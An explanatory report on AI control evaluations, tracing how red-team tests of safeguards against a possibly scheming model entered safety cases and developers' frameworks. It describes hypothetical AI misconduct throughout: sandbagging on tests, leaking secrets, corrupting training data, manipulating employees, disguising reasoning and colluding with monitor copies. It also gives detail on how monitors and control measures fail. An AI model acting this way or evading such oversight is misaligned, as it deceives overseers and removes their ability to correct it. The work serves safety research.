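# How control evaluations entered AI safety cases and developers' safety frameworks

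## What is a control evaluation, and what counts as adopting one?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an artificial intelligence system would still prevent serious harm if the system were working to defeat them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit research group in California, proposed the method in December 2023. Since then it has appeared in outlines of safety arguments, the British government's research programme and AI developers' published safety policies. That alone doesn't show how far the method has been adopted, because a company can mention a test without running it, or run it without acting on the result.

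### Safeguards for a model nobody can vouch for

Developers have no dependable way to check that a trained AI model has the aims they wanted. Current methods cannot guarantee that it does, according to *Our Research Agenda* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The agenda adds that the danger grows as models become able to do catastrophic damage on their own. Researchers call a model misaligned when its aims differ from its developers'. They worry most about scheming, in which the model also hides the difference. Good behaviour is weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming model would look well behaved. Ordinary defences against misuse also help little, because developers did not design them to withstand deliberate subversion by the model itself, as AISI explains in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities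 and mitigations*.

AI control focuses on safeguards and leaves open what the model's aims are. The approach in AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* is to assume that a model might be scheming and to protect against that possibility. The protections, or control measures, include monitoring the model's reasoning, restricting its access to sensitive resources, requiring human approval for consequential actions and keeping the ability to shut a deployment down.

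Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger set out the idea in *AI Control* (2023), announced on 13 December. In the version presented at a leading machine learning conference the following July, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety measures that make a model try to avoid harm from measures that stop it causing harm even if it tries. They propose building measures of the second kind and then attacking them. They tested this on programming tasks, where they treated a stronger model, GPT-4, as untrustworthy and checked the code it wrote using a weaker model they trusted and a limited amount of skilled human labour. Some of the arrangements improved substantially on simple baselines.

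Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that AI companies should make sure their safeguards prevent unacceptable outcomes even when a misaligned model tries to subvert them. It also argues that companies could meet this standard without a fundamental breakthrough, at least for the first AI systems useful enough to transform the economy or research. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because companies already know how to build monitoring and access restrictions, while proving that a model has good aims may require science that does not exist yet.

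### The two teams

In a control evaluation, a blue team playing the developer competes against a red team playing a hostile model. The blue team chooses and combines control measures, and tries to get useful work out of the model without letting anything terrible happen. The red team designs an attacker and tries to cause harm through the AI system despite these measures. In the environments AISI builds for control evaluations, the attacker has a legitimate job, of the sort a software company might give an AI agent, and a harmful task that it must finish without the safeguards catching it.

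How hard a control evaluation is to pass depends on its rules. In its 2024 plans for work on safety arguments, AISI used a control test to show how many choices such an argument has to spell out: where the model is working, which control mechanisms are in place, and what limits bind the red team, such as whether it may repeatedly try to break the model's trained restraint. A red team with one attempt and no knowledge of the safeguards is a much easier test than one with weeks to study them, so two companies could both report that their safeguards passed and mean very different things.

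If the red team fails, the blue team has evidence that even a model trying to cause harm could not have brought about the outcomes tested. If the red team succeeds, it has found a weakness that a hostile model could exploit. Neither result shows whether the real model is hostile, because the evaluation is not designed to test that.

How much to trust a pass depends on the red team. A red team's failure is negative evidence, and AISI observes that such evidence needs a positive argument that the team had the skill to find a flaw and good reason to want to. The test setting must also resemble the real one, so AISI has tried to copy the code and infrastructure of leading developers. Human review is a weak point here. Many control measures end with a person looking at whatever the monitoring has flagged, but earlier research used language models in place of those people, and AISI wants studies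 with real human auditors. Until there are more of these studies, a pass that depends on human review rests on an assumption about how well tired or hurried reviewers do their jobs.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how strong the imagined attacker should be. Early work required control measures to survive the best attacks known to humans. In a paper dated 11 April 2025 (DataGuidance, *UK*, 2025), AISI argued that this standard was stricter than near-term models required. Such models were unlikely to find the best response to every safeguard, so developers could use what they knew of a model's limits to choose less demanding measures. The safeguards then depend on an estimate of what the model cannot do, which developers have to redo for every new model. AISI also thinks existing control methods are insufficient for systems whose capacity for scheming vastly exceeds that of humans.

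### Why the red team supplies the hostile behaviour

If evaluators simply put the real model behind the safeguards and watched it for a while, a scheming model would have every reason to behave during the test and wait for a better opportunity. Weeks of good behavior would fit a trustworthy model and a scheming one equally well, and neither model would have tested the safeguards.

The red team substitutes an attack policy for the model's own choices, meaning hostile behaviour that people design and the test system carries out. In the 2023 experiments GPT-4 was, in the words of Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, a "stand-in for a potentially deceptive model"; the experimenters did not need to believe that GPT-4 was deceptive. Redwood Research's *AI Control* distinguishes a model's capability to subvert safeguards, which a control evaluation measures,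 from its propensity to do so, which the evaluation does not measure. Capability is easier to test, since the testers can instruct or train a system to attack as effectively as it can.

Recent developments have strengthened the case for this approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, prepared with help from more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Its priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may therefore understate its abilities or conceal its misalignment. Redwood Research concludes that as models get better at recognising tests, it becomes harder to verify that they are trustworthy and more important to limit the damage if they are not.

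Supplying the attack does not fully remove the problem. The red team usually needs an AI system to carry out its plan, often the same model being considered for deployment, and if that model underperformed unnoticed, the safeguards would look better than they are. One of the main claims in the control safety case that AISI helped to sketch in 2025 is therefore that the red team succeeded in drawing out the model's full ability. One remedy, which AISI has proposed to investigate, is to retrain the attacking model instead of only giving it instructions.

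### Safety cases and safety frameworks

Deciding whether to deploy a model takes an argument as well as test results, and that argument is usually called a safety case. The term comes from older industries. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that gives "compelling, comprehensible and valid" grounds for believing a system safe when people use it for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. ASEMS's *Safety Case*, an entry in the ministry's online safety guidance that follows Issue 6 of the standard, calls this setting the "given operating environment". The environment is important for AI because it includes the control measures. If a developer moves the same model somewhere with weaker monitoring, the old safety case no longer covers it.

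Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that a developer might use. Three kinds recur throughout the later literature.

In an inability argument, a developer claims that the model is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting. For example, the developer might show that the model fails at tasks resembling the early steps of a serious cyberattack, even after training meant to help it succeed.

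A control argument is the claim that a model could not cause a particular harm given the measures around it. For example, a model might be capable of stealing confidential data, but monitoring and access limits prevent it from getting the data out.

In an alignment argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm even though it could. The evidence might be that the model followed the developer's rules across a wide range of tests that the developer has good reason to think are reliable.

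Clymer and colleagues add a fourth category for the more distant future, in which people defer to the judgement of AI advisers that have earned their trust. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) uses only inability, control and alignment, and divides inability into being unable to scheme and being unable to cause harm by scheming.

Control and inability arguments both concern what a model is able to do, and Clymer and colleagues give them nearly the same structure. But a control argument holds only while the control measures stay in place and keep working, so developers have little reason to use one when a simpler argument will do. In 2024 AISI judged that existing models lacked the capabilities for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that capability tests were therefore sufficient evidence. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to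 move from inability to control arguments as models improved, and later to trustworthiness arguments. On that view, demand for control evaluations should rise when developers can no longer say that their models are too weak to be dangerous.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of model capability to the safeguards it will require. The requirements are usually conditional. For example, if a model can give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, the company must apply stronger security and closer monitoring before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers committed to publishing such frameworks. A framework sets out in advance what a company must do or show, and a safety case is one way of showing it for a particular model. A framework can therefore call for a safety case without specifying the kind of argument it should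 contain.

### Four degrees of adoption

For an organisation, adopting control evaluations can mean citing the method, promising to use it, carrying it out, or relying on the result in a decision to deploy.

Citing control evaluations requires the least commitment, because an author can describe them or recommend more work on them without obliging anyone to run one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is an almost pure example of citing. It lists control research among its priorities and describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

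A promise commits a named organisation to future conduct. For example, a developer might write in its safety framework that once a model crosses a certain threshold, the company will test its safeguards against a red team before letting its engineers use the model. AISI cited a passage in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework as evidence that developers were taking up the subject. That passage is about detecting when models might gain the ability to undermine human control, which is reasonable to promise but is a different exercise from attacking the safeguards meant to contain that ability.

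An organisation carries out a control evaluation when its red team attacks and there is a result to report. The 2023 experiments qualify, but they were research, and no company's plans to release a model depended on the outcome. The same applies to the mock control evaluations that AISI has said it intends to run in its replicas of developers' systems.

A company relies on a control evaluation only when it bases a decision on the result. For example, it might let a model edit its internal code because a red team failed to get harmful changes past the monitoring, when it would have kept the model out had the red team succeeded. Defence procurement gives an idea of what routine reliance looks like. Under ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a project should produce a report on its safety case before user trials, and again before the equipment enters service. Officials may go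 ahead despite gaps in the evidence, but they should then consider how to tell users about the resulting limits and how to enforce them. Anyone checking afterwards can find the decision and the argument behind it.

The degrees of adoption are harder to apply than they look, partly because AISI has argued that developers are already doing AI control. It counts human approval of an agent's actions and ordinary red-teaming as basic versions. This is partly right, but if every approval prompt counted, nearly every developer would have adopted the method before it had a name. A narrower test is whether anyone attacked the safeguards on the assumption that the model was hostile.

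The other complication is that a developer may combine arguments. It may claim both that its model is too weak to do serious harm and that its safeguards would stop the model if it tried, and it may have run a careful control evaluation to support the second claim. But if it would have deployed the model based on the first claim alone, the evaluation did not affect the decision to deploy.

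## How did control evaluations enter safety cases in 2024?

Early in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Fabien Roger, who had co-written the 2023 control paper, proposed that developers could use control evaluations as evidence in a safety case. Over the rest of the year, researchers at universities, safety organisations and one leading developer worked out where such evidence would fit and what else a developer would have to show. All of this work concerned hypothetical deployments.

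### What each kind of argument has to prove

In a report dated 6 March 2024, Clymer and colleagues at Columbia, Harvard, Cambridge and the Center for AI Policy argued that existing demands for evidence of safety were too vague. A proposed Californian bill, for example, called for a "positive safety determination" without making clear what it should contain. In their scheme, the developer describes the whole deployment, including the human reviewers and the software around the model, and then names the outcomes it must rule out, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) leaving the company's servers. The developer then argues that each part of the system is unlikely to cause these outcomes, alone or in combination with other parts.

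An inability argument has to hold in every setting the model could realistically reach, even an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team lists the ways users or the model could cause the harm if nothing restrained them, then designs simpler tasks that the model has to fail. The developer must show that training the model on these tasks would have revealed the ability if it existed, and that the model won't acquire it during deployment. The developer must also show that the red team is nearly as good at finding strategies as real attackers. This is hard to justify, because attackers may build software around the model that the red team never thought of.

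A developer making a control argument has to show that neither the model nor its users can get around the restrictions. Clymer and colleagues assume that some users and some models will follow the best strategy they have. Their version of control therefore covers malicious users as well as scheming models, and is broader than the problem Redwood Research started from.

For a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to show that the model will keep behaving as well as it did in testing. Users may try harder to break the model than the evaluators did, and a rare input that testing missed may trigger disastrous behaviour. The developer may also have to show that the model isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, which Clymer and colleagues thought would probably take fundamental advances in research. For a deference argument, people would need grounds to believe that AI advisers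 judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers and consistently give their best judgement.

The report rates sixteen example arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful AI. Monitoring is among the three that rank highest overall, though no argument gets the top score on all three criteria.

### Arguing that a scheming model is safe

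In November *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* took up one danger in much more detail. Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote most of it, with co-authors from Redwood Research, the UK institute and elsewhere. The paper leaves out human misuse and breaks the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes)

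The product is close to zero if any factor is, so a developer can choose which factor to argue is small. The formula is mainly an aid to reasoning because, according to the paper, estimates of these probabilities made with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

A developer arguing *scheming inability* claims that the model cannot scheme. To scheme, a model has to recognise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, then work out that it should play along, evade the oversight or change the overseers' goals. The developer tests for this reasoning and assumes that the tests measure it properly and that a model unable to scheme could not cause the same disasters in another way. The second assumption might not hold, because someone could secretly train a fairly weak model to plant flaws in code under certain conditions, and the model would not need to devise the plan.

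In an argument from *harm inability*, the developer accepts that the model might scheme but claims that it couldn't cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. The evidence comes from tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, sabotaging AI research or persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. The list of abilities must be complete, and the tests must cover it and be realistic enough to predict what would happen in deployment. According to the paper, there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that a list of threats is complete.

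Both inability arguments fail if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might address this by showing that the model cannot sandbag, or by monitoring its reasoning during the test. The developer might also train the model on excellent examples of nearly identical tasks, making it hard for the model to pretend to be bad at them. This should work best for questions with a single short answer. In a long task, the model's own earlier steps can lead to situations unlike its training examples, and nobody knew whether an advanced model could exploit this difference to keep sandbagging.

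The *harm control* argument has the same problem with sandbagging and needs the same confidence that the tests cover every serious threat. It also adds four assumptions of its own:

- The red team is better at subverting the control measures than the model is. The paper knows of no reliable way to demonstrate this. It considers the assumption plausible for now, because a red team can learn from failed attacks, while a model would probably be caught after its first.
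- Both teams have the right incentives. A red team with shares in the company may not look very hard for reasons to delay a launch, so the paper suggests paying for flaws found or bringing in outsiders such as government institutes.
- The control measures keep working throughout the deployment, even as human reviewers lose concentration after months without an incident.
- Nobody steals the model, since a thief could run it without the safeguards.

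The paper adds a judge to the blue and red teams to keep the contest fair. The red team proposes a way the model could cause harm and a test for it, the blue team can object that the proposal is unfair, and the judge decides whether the test should go ahead. If the safeguards fail, the blue team revises them and another round begins. The red team can keep making proposals after deployment, and the judge can pause the system if a proposal is serious enough. According to the paper, nobody had tried this process extensively in practice.

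*Alignment* arguments, which concern whether a model that can scheme will do so, play only a supporting role because there was too little agreement on how to make a strong one.

### A case that rests on control

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* works through an example of internal deployment. A company wants to use an AI agent to prepare training data for other models, which it will supply to outside partners. The agent can complete tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, and the paper predicted that leading developers' systems would be able to do this by early 2026. The danger is that the agent secretly corrupts the data and so controls how the later models behave.

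The imagined developer tries a scheming inability argument but has to abandon it, because the model reasons well about scheming when it can do so openly, has some ability to disguise that reasoning, and will often work without a human watching. A harm inability argument also fails, because in a simulation of the deployment the agent succeeds about half the time when told to corrupt the data.

The developer then turns to control. The blue team starts with a weaker, trusted model that checks the agent's work and sends the most suspicious outputs to human reviewers, but the red team gets past it. The blue team next uses a stronger monitor built on the same model as the agent. That monitor might scheme too, so the red team is allowed to direct its behaviour as well, and wins again. In the third round the blue team adds detectors for signs of malicious behaviour in the model's internal activity.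 The automated checks now miss 1% of attacks, and the human reviewers miss 0.5% of those flagged to them, so about 1.5% go undetected. The agent fails at half of these, which leaves roughly a 0.75% chance that it succeeds, and the judge accepts this.

The numbers are invented. In the final round, the red team may not train its attacks against the new detectors because, according to the paper, the blue team could not win if it did. Separate tests are supposed to show that the agent could not learn to evade the detectors by itself, so the control argument depends on an inability argument. The paper notes that nobody had yet validated such detectors in this way.

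The 0.75% also applies only if the agent attacks. Clymer and colleagues had given 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If corrupted data counted as a catastrophe, this deployment would meet that standard only if the agent were less than about 13% likely to attack. A control argument is attractive because it doesn't require estimating that likelihood, but a developer with a strict enough threshold may have to estimate it anyway.

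The supporting alignment argument provides some evidence, but it is weak. The developer puts the agent in 1,000 tempting situations, such as an apparent chance to disable its oversight, and it acts safely and honestly in 99.9% of them. The paper points out that a scheming model might take only one opportunity in 10,000, and a test of 1,000 situations would have about a 10% chance of catching such a model even once. A stricter judge might also have asked about the remaining 0.1%, since the test was meant to detect even a single clear attempt to escape oversight.

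### Anthropic's three sketches

Also in November, Roger Grosse published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. ASL-4, a level in the company's safety framework, covers models that might enable catastrophic misuse, replicate themselves in the real world or carry out AI research on their own. The framework calls for an affirmative safety case against some of the dangers at this level, but it was unclear how to write one for a model capable of sophisticated strategy. Grosse focused on the risk that such a model would sabotage the company's tests or monitoring.

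One sketch relies on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find signs of deception. Another examines whether training rewards deception, on the theory that a model is less likely to learn behavior that isn't rewarded.

The sketch based on control starts from the possibility that the model is malign and strategically deceptive. Anthropic would restrict the model to approved internal uses or verified outside customers, and use weaker, trusted models to flag suspicious outputs. It would also test this monitoring against deliberate attacks and place the model in realistic situations where misbehaving would bring large gains. If these measures worked, Anthropic could put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe even for a misaligned model, because it would probably detect an attack during testing or use.

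Grosse presented the sketches as hypothetical examples for gathering feedback, not as official policy or predictions. He wrote that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". In the control sketch, the limits on deployment would make the model less useful, and realistic test situations would be expensive to build. It was also an open problem whether anyone could show that a model couldn't tell these test situations from real ones.

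This counts as citing on the scale of citing, promising, carrying out and relying on control evaluations. It still mattered because a researcher was working through the method on the company's own blog, for a level in the company's own framework. One enthusiastic reader thought that the chance of an AI catastrophe would fall by half if companies routinely published real safety cases in this much detail, but after some argument lowered the estimated reduction to about a quarter. The reader expected that real safety cases would be written late and in a hurry, and would not be published.

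### Does the test have to fool the model?

Grosse's control sketch called for test situations that the model could not distinguish from real deployment. Shlegeris replied that the control measures in the sketch didn't require this. The red team instructs or trains the model to attack, so the situation can be visibly fake. But attacking must be at least as easy in the test situations as in real ones, so the tests should offer as many good opportunities and be as confusing to the monitoring model.

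He added that disguising tests as real situations might not work anyway. If a model faces 1,000 test situations and a million real ones, it can be 99.9% sure that any given situation is real, however realistic the tests are.

Another participant defended the requirement as a precaution against sandbagging, since a model that recognised a control evaluation might attack badly on purpose, but conceded that disguising the evaluation would be unnecessary if the red team could reliably draw out the model's full ability. The objection was that a red team can hardly ask a model to attack without revealing the test. The red team therefore has to deal with sandbagging directly, and a more realistic test environment won't help.

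The critics had the better argument about control evaluations, though sandbagging remains a problem. As Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* explains, the red team can study the kinds of situations that will come up and practise against the monitor, but it does not see the specific test cases. The model has to adapt the attack to each case, so it could still hold back unless the red team had trained it well.

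Tests must be realistic when evaluators want to know what the model would choose to do, as in the tempting situations that Grosse also proposed. But convincing fakes may take a lot of work to make. One commenter imagined a user asking a model to proofread an unpublished graduate textbook on number theory, and few evaluators would write a textbook for one test. The same difficulty arises when the monitor itself could scheme, because the company needs to know whether it would report a real attack. Redwood's side suggested inserting fake attacks into records of the model's real work in that case.

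### A small circle

In late 2024, an applicant for a job at the UK institute estimated that fewer than ten people were working full-time explicitly on control. The applicant still thought control might become the next major focus of near-term safety work, and noted that developers were already showing some interest, partly because the work overlapped with security measures they wanted anyway.

Shlegeris was trying to spread the idea. In a talk on 24 October 2024, he described "our plans for promoting AI control" and invited the audience to help. He had co-written the 2023 paper and the early 2024 proposal, and he contributed to the scheming paper that appeared in November. He and Grosse also co-wrote a paper on sabotage tests that Anthropic published that year.

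By November, Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the March report, was at the evaluation organisation METR and had also worked on the scheming paper. Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute commented on its drafts. Irving then co-wrote *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, published in January 2025, with Korbak, Clymer and colleagues. Three of its five authors had worked on the scheming paper. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, Clymer described the new work as turning "crayon drawings of safety cases into blueprints".

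The papers of 2024 shouldn't count as several independent judgements that control evaluations work, because some of the same people were developing the same proposal in them. Developers still relied mainly on inability arguments at the time. But Redwood did not produce all of this work alone. The March report does not list Redwood as any author's employer, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote the first version of the harm control argument in the scheming paper.

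The idea spread largely through shared drafts, joint papers and job changes, well before there was much practical experience to support it. It could therefore reach developers without outside pressure. For example, Fabien Roger, who had helped write the original control paper, was by October 2025 on the team that wrote Anthropic's pilot report on the risk from its own models (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

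## How does a control safety case argue from a test to a deployment?

In their January 2025 sketch, Korbak and colleagues imagine a developer trying to show that an AI agent working inside an AI company won't leak sensitive information, the only harm the sketch covers. In a mock-up of the company's systems, a red team has tried to leak dummy data and has nearly always failed. The developer then has to argue from that result that the agent won't leak sensitive information in the real company, where the tasks are different, the work goes on for much longer and a hostile model would make its own plans.

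### The agent, the leak and the 1%

In *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk dated 28 March, Korbak (2025) described the agent as a language model that helps with software engineering. It can run code in an isolated workspace and use the internet. Its work also gives it access to secrets, such as the code behind the developer's newest model designs, and the developer fears that the agent will post them on the public internet.

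A monitor reads each action the agent proposes, along with the agent's written reasoning, and scores how suspicious they look. Depending on the score, the system runs the action or sends it to a person for review. The monitor is another copy of the agent's model, so the developer has to allow for the possibility that the two copies would cooperate.

The safety case's top-level claim is that, with these control measures in place, the probability of a leak is at most 1%. To support it, the developer argues that a risk of this size is acceptable and that the red team's results give an upper bound on the real risk.

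No experiment can settle whether 1% is acceptable. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine AI safety cases from the standpoint of safety engineering and describe a principle behind British safety regulation, under which whoever is responsible for a risk should reduce it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Under this principle, a developer at 0.9% should still add a cheap safeguard if it could bring the figure down to 0.2%. A fixed threshold is cruder, but setting one in advance makes it harder for a company to justify deployment after a bad result.

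The case covers only leaks. The same agent might plant flaws in the company's software or persuade an employee to give it more access, and the developer would need a separate argument for each. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) provides one for the manipulation of employees. It closely follows the structure of the January sketch, so the structure seems to work for other harms. Each harm still needs its own evidence, because a test of whether an agent can leak files shows very little about whether it can persuade people.

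The test has five steps. The blue team sets up the control measures. The red team studies them, works out strategies for leaking data and asks the developer for tasks in which those strategies would have a good chance of working. The red team then produces substitutes for a hostile model, usually by instructing a model to attack or by retraining it. The substitutes run in a stand-in deployment with the control measures on. The blue team may examine a substitute beforehand and reject it, as a real developer could reject a model that looked dangerous. Finally, the developer scales up the results to estimate how often the red team would succeed in a full-size deployment.

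The choice of tasks matters because any set of safeguards would pass if the tasks never gave the agent a chance to leak anything. Clymer wrote in his Redwood Research commentary on the sketch that the tasks have to fit the particular attacks the developer is worried about. A company therefore can't use one standard test for everything.

The test results give an upper bound on the risk only if three claims are true. The red team must have drawn out the model's full ability to leak data, the control measures must work at least as well in deployment as in the test, and the developer must have extrapolated conservatively. If any of these claims is false, the real risk may be higher than the estimate.

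### Was the red team good enough?

The red team has to match a hostile version of the model in both strategy and the skill to carry it out on each task. People can supply the strategy, but the model that carries it out might be sandbagging.

The best evidence that a test measured the model's full skill at attacking is that the red team retrained the model on many attacks until it stopped improving. Comparing the model's attacks with its honest work of similar difficulty also helps. If it writes excellent code on honest tasks but does poorly whenever the red team asks it to attack, it is probably not attacking as well as it can.

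For strategy, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest telling the red team about the safeguards and documenting how thoroughly it searched for attacks. Knowing about the safeguards can make up for some of the ideas the red team missed, but how much is a guess, and the documents can only list strategies that somebody thought of.

The claim can be false even if everyone on the red team is competent and honest. The model may know of a weakness that they don't. They may also have chosen one way of producing attacks when another would have worked much better. In November 2026 UK AISI reported that the choice of attack policy can make evaluations of monitors misleading. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes arguing convincingly from such stand-in attacks to a real deployment as an open problem.

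A red team can also be too strong. UK AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, published in July 2026, lists how to find attacks that are both strong and realistic as an open question. A red team may get to practise against a monitor in ways that a deployed model could not. If it then gets past the monitor, the developer has to decide whether it has found a real weakness or an attack that would never happen. A wrong decision means either adding expensive safeguards that nobody needs or leaving a real weakness unfixed.

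### Will the safeguards work as well after launch?

Korbak said in his talk that this claim means the company deploys the same control measures it tested. The written sketch also requires those measures to be at least as effective in deployment as they were in the test. Identical software can work less well under new conditions. A monitor tested on short, tidy programming tasks may have to process tasks that run for days, and a reviewer who checked ten alerts a day may get two hundred.

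A developer can support the claim by making the test harder than deployment. Dassanayake and colleagues propose leaving some safeguards out of the test, or giving the model more access than it will have in deployment. If the safeguards in the test still hold, the developer has a margin of safety. When the harm is manipulation, the people or AI systems that play the employees should be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee, because a hostile model may be able to choose whom to approach.

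Developers can also make the test more like the deployment. *Simulated Control Evals* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) used a deployment's own tasks and environments to simulate attacks without executing them there. The simulations predicted more accurately how well control would work than real attacks in a separate test setting did. This suggests that using the right tasks improves accuracy more than simulating the attacks reduces it. However, the deployment was itself a research environment, and the paper leaves open how far the result extends, especially once people start tuning attacks and safeguards against the simulator.

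A developer should also specify the conditions that its safety case covers. The case might cover up to 50,000 tasks a month, a certain rate of false alarms and only the version of the monitor that the red team attacked. If the deployment went outside those conditions, the developer would have to test again.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases, including the control sketch, focus mostly on whether a finished system is safe to release, with some monitoring afterwards, and cover too little of the rest of its life. Engineers in older industries begin a safety case when development starts and revise it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case for its safety.

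Their criticism is less damaging to a control argument than to a claim that the model is trustworthy, because a control argument doesn't depend on how training shaped the model's aims. But it does apply to the safeguards. Engineers will update the monitor, the company will find new uses for the agent, and busy employees will look for ways to avoid a slow review. A test before launch covers none of these changes, so the developer has to keep checking the claim for as long as the agent is in use.

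### Did the developer extrapolate conservatively?

The developer has to estimate the risk of a real deployment from a much smaller stand-in deployment. Suppose the stand-in deployment consists of 2,000 research tasks, and the red team's substitute model attacks in only 20 of them. If every attack fails, the developer has seen only 20 failed attacks. An attack that works one time in ten would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. The developer can get better evidence by having the substitute model attack much more often than a cautious schemer would, then correcting the estimate for the higher attack rate.

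An average success rate can also understate the risk. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 tasks offer an attack that succeeds half the time, while the rest offer no opportunity at all. A model that attacked in a task chosen at random would succeed 0.5% of the time, but one that could recognise the good opportunities would wait for one and have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. To make a conservative estimate, the developer has to assume that the model can recognise these opportunities, unless there is evidence that it can't.

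Scaling up also assumes that a long deployment resembles many short ones. Clymer worried in his Redwood Research commentary that the test tasks might be useless, because models could pursue strategies over periods too long to simulate. More one-day tests won't reveal a plan that takes six months to carry out. The developer would have to prevent such plans in some other way, for instance by limiting what the agent can remember from one task to the next.

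The evidence for this claim is therefore partly statistical and partly based on pessimistic assumptions. Dassanayake and colleagues would also accept a safety margin that keeps the total risk acceptable even if deployment conditions differ from test conditions. It is hard to say how large the margin should be, because the developer doesn't know which differences will matter. In July 2026, UK AISI still considered it an open question how to use red-teaming results to estimate the likelihood that an agent will evade a safety measure.

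### A worked illustration

This illustration uses invented numbers and a very simple model of a deployment. Each time the agent tries to leak data, it succeeds with probability *s*, and the safeguards catch it with probability *c*. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed, and the agent can try again. The first catch ends the deployment.

The agent might succeed on its first attempt, on its second after one unnoticed failure, on its third after two, and so on. Adding up these possibilities gives:

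P(leak before the first catch) = *s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + … = *s* / (*s* + *c*)

Suppose the test gives *s* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.8. The probability of a leak is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. This is only slightly more than the 2% risk from a single attempt, because the safeguards will probably catch the agent before it gets many more. A developer that has promised to keep the probability to 1% or less would need, with the same *c*, an *s* of about 0.008 or lower, or roughly one success in 124 attempts at most.

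Now suppose that the red team was weak and a real schemer would succeed with *s* = 0.1. If *c* is still 0.8, the probability of a leak is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. The developer's test results would be the same, so it would still report 2.4%.

Weaker safeguards have a similar effect. If reviewers become overloaded and *c* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the risk rises to about 9% even with *s* at 0.02. The agent is no better at leaking data, but more of its failures go unnoticed, so it gets more attempts.

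Even if every attack in the test fails, the test may be too small to support the developer's claim. If the substitute attacked 100 times and never succeeded, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that *s* was below about 3%. With *c* at 0.8, that would allow a risk of up to about 3.6%. To support the 1% claim, the developer would need around 370 attacks without a success, and those attacks would have to be as good as the real model's.

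The formula also assumes that the developer shuts the agent down after catching it once. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls this the "catch-then-shut-down plan" and considers it plausible that developers would adopt it. But a developer may keep the agent running because it has come to depend heavily on it or fears falling behind competitors. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues that safety planning must also consider developers who knowingly deploy scheming models.

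If the developer stops only at the *k*th catch, the probability of a leak becomes 1 − (*c*/(*s* + *c*))^*k*. With *s* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.8, waiting for the tenth catch instead of stopping at the first raises it from 2.4% to about 22%. With *s* = 0.1, it rises from 11% to about 69%. These figures are pessimistic because they assume that the developer changes nothing after each catch, when it would presumably tighten the safeguards. Still, the result depends heavily on the company's willingness to stop, which a red team can't easily test. A safety case that relies on shutdown should name the person who can order it and explain why that person would.

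### How the test changes as models improve

Korbak and several colleagues followed up the sketch in April 2025 by proposing to match control measures to a model's limits. They described a series of AI control levels (ACLs), which determine the rules of the control evaluation, especially what the red team may do. Korbak wanted the red team to be only slightly stronger than the scheming models that worry the developer, so that the estimate would still be an upper bound but the safeguards wouldn't be needlessly expensive.

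In this scheme, the developer begins with the model's capabilities. These determine how the developer will use the model, including how closely people will supervise it, at what scale it will work and how much is at stake. The developer then identifies the risks, designs a control evaluation to match them and looks for control measures that pass it. The results go into the safety case.

AISI puts models that cannot scheme competently at ACL-0 and models vastly better at scheming than humans at ACL-5. Korbak's talk covered ACL-1 through ACL-5.

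| Level | What the model can do | What the red team may do | General approach to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-1 | Pick up misaligned aims from its instructions or documents during a task | Instruct the model to attack | Isolated workspace, monitoring of written reasoning, human approval |
| ACL-2 | Deliberately disguise its written reasoning | Retrain the model to use particular disguises | A second copy of the model monitors the reasoning |
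| ACL-3 | Hold consistent misaligned aims from training and coordinate with its copies | Retrain the model to follow general attack strategies | Extra measures against cooperation between copies |
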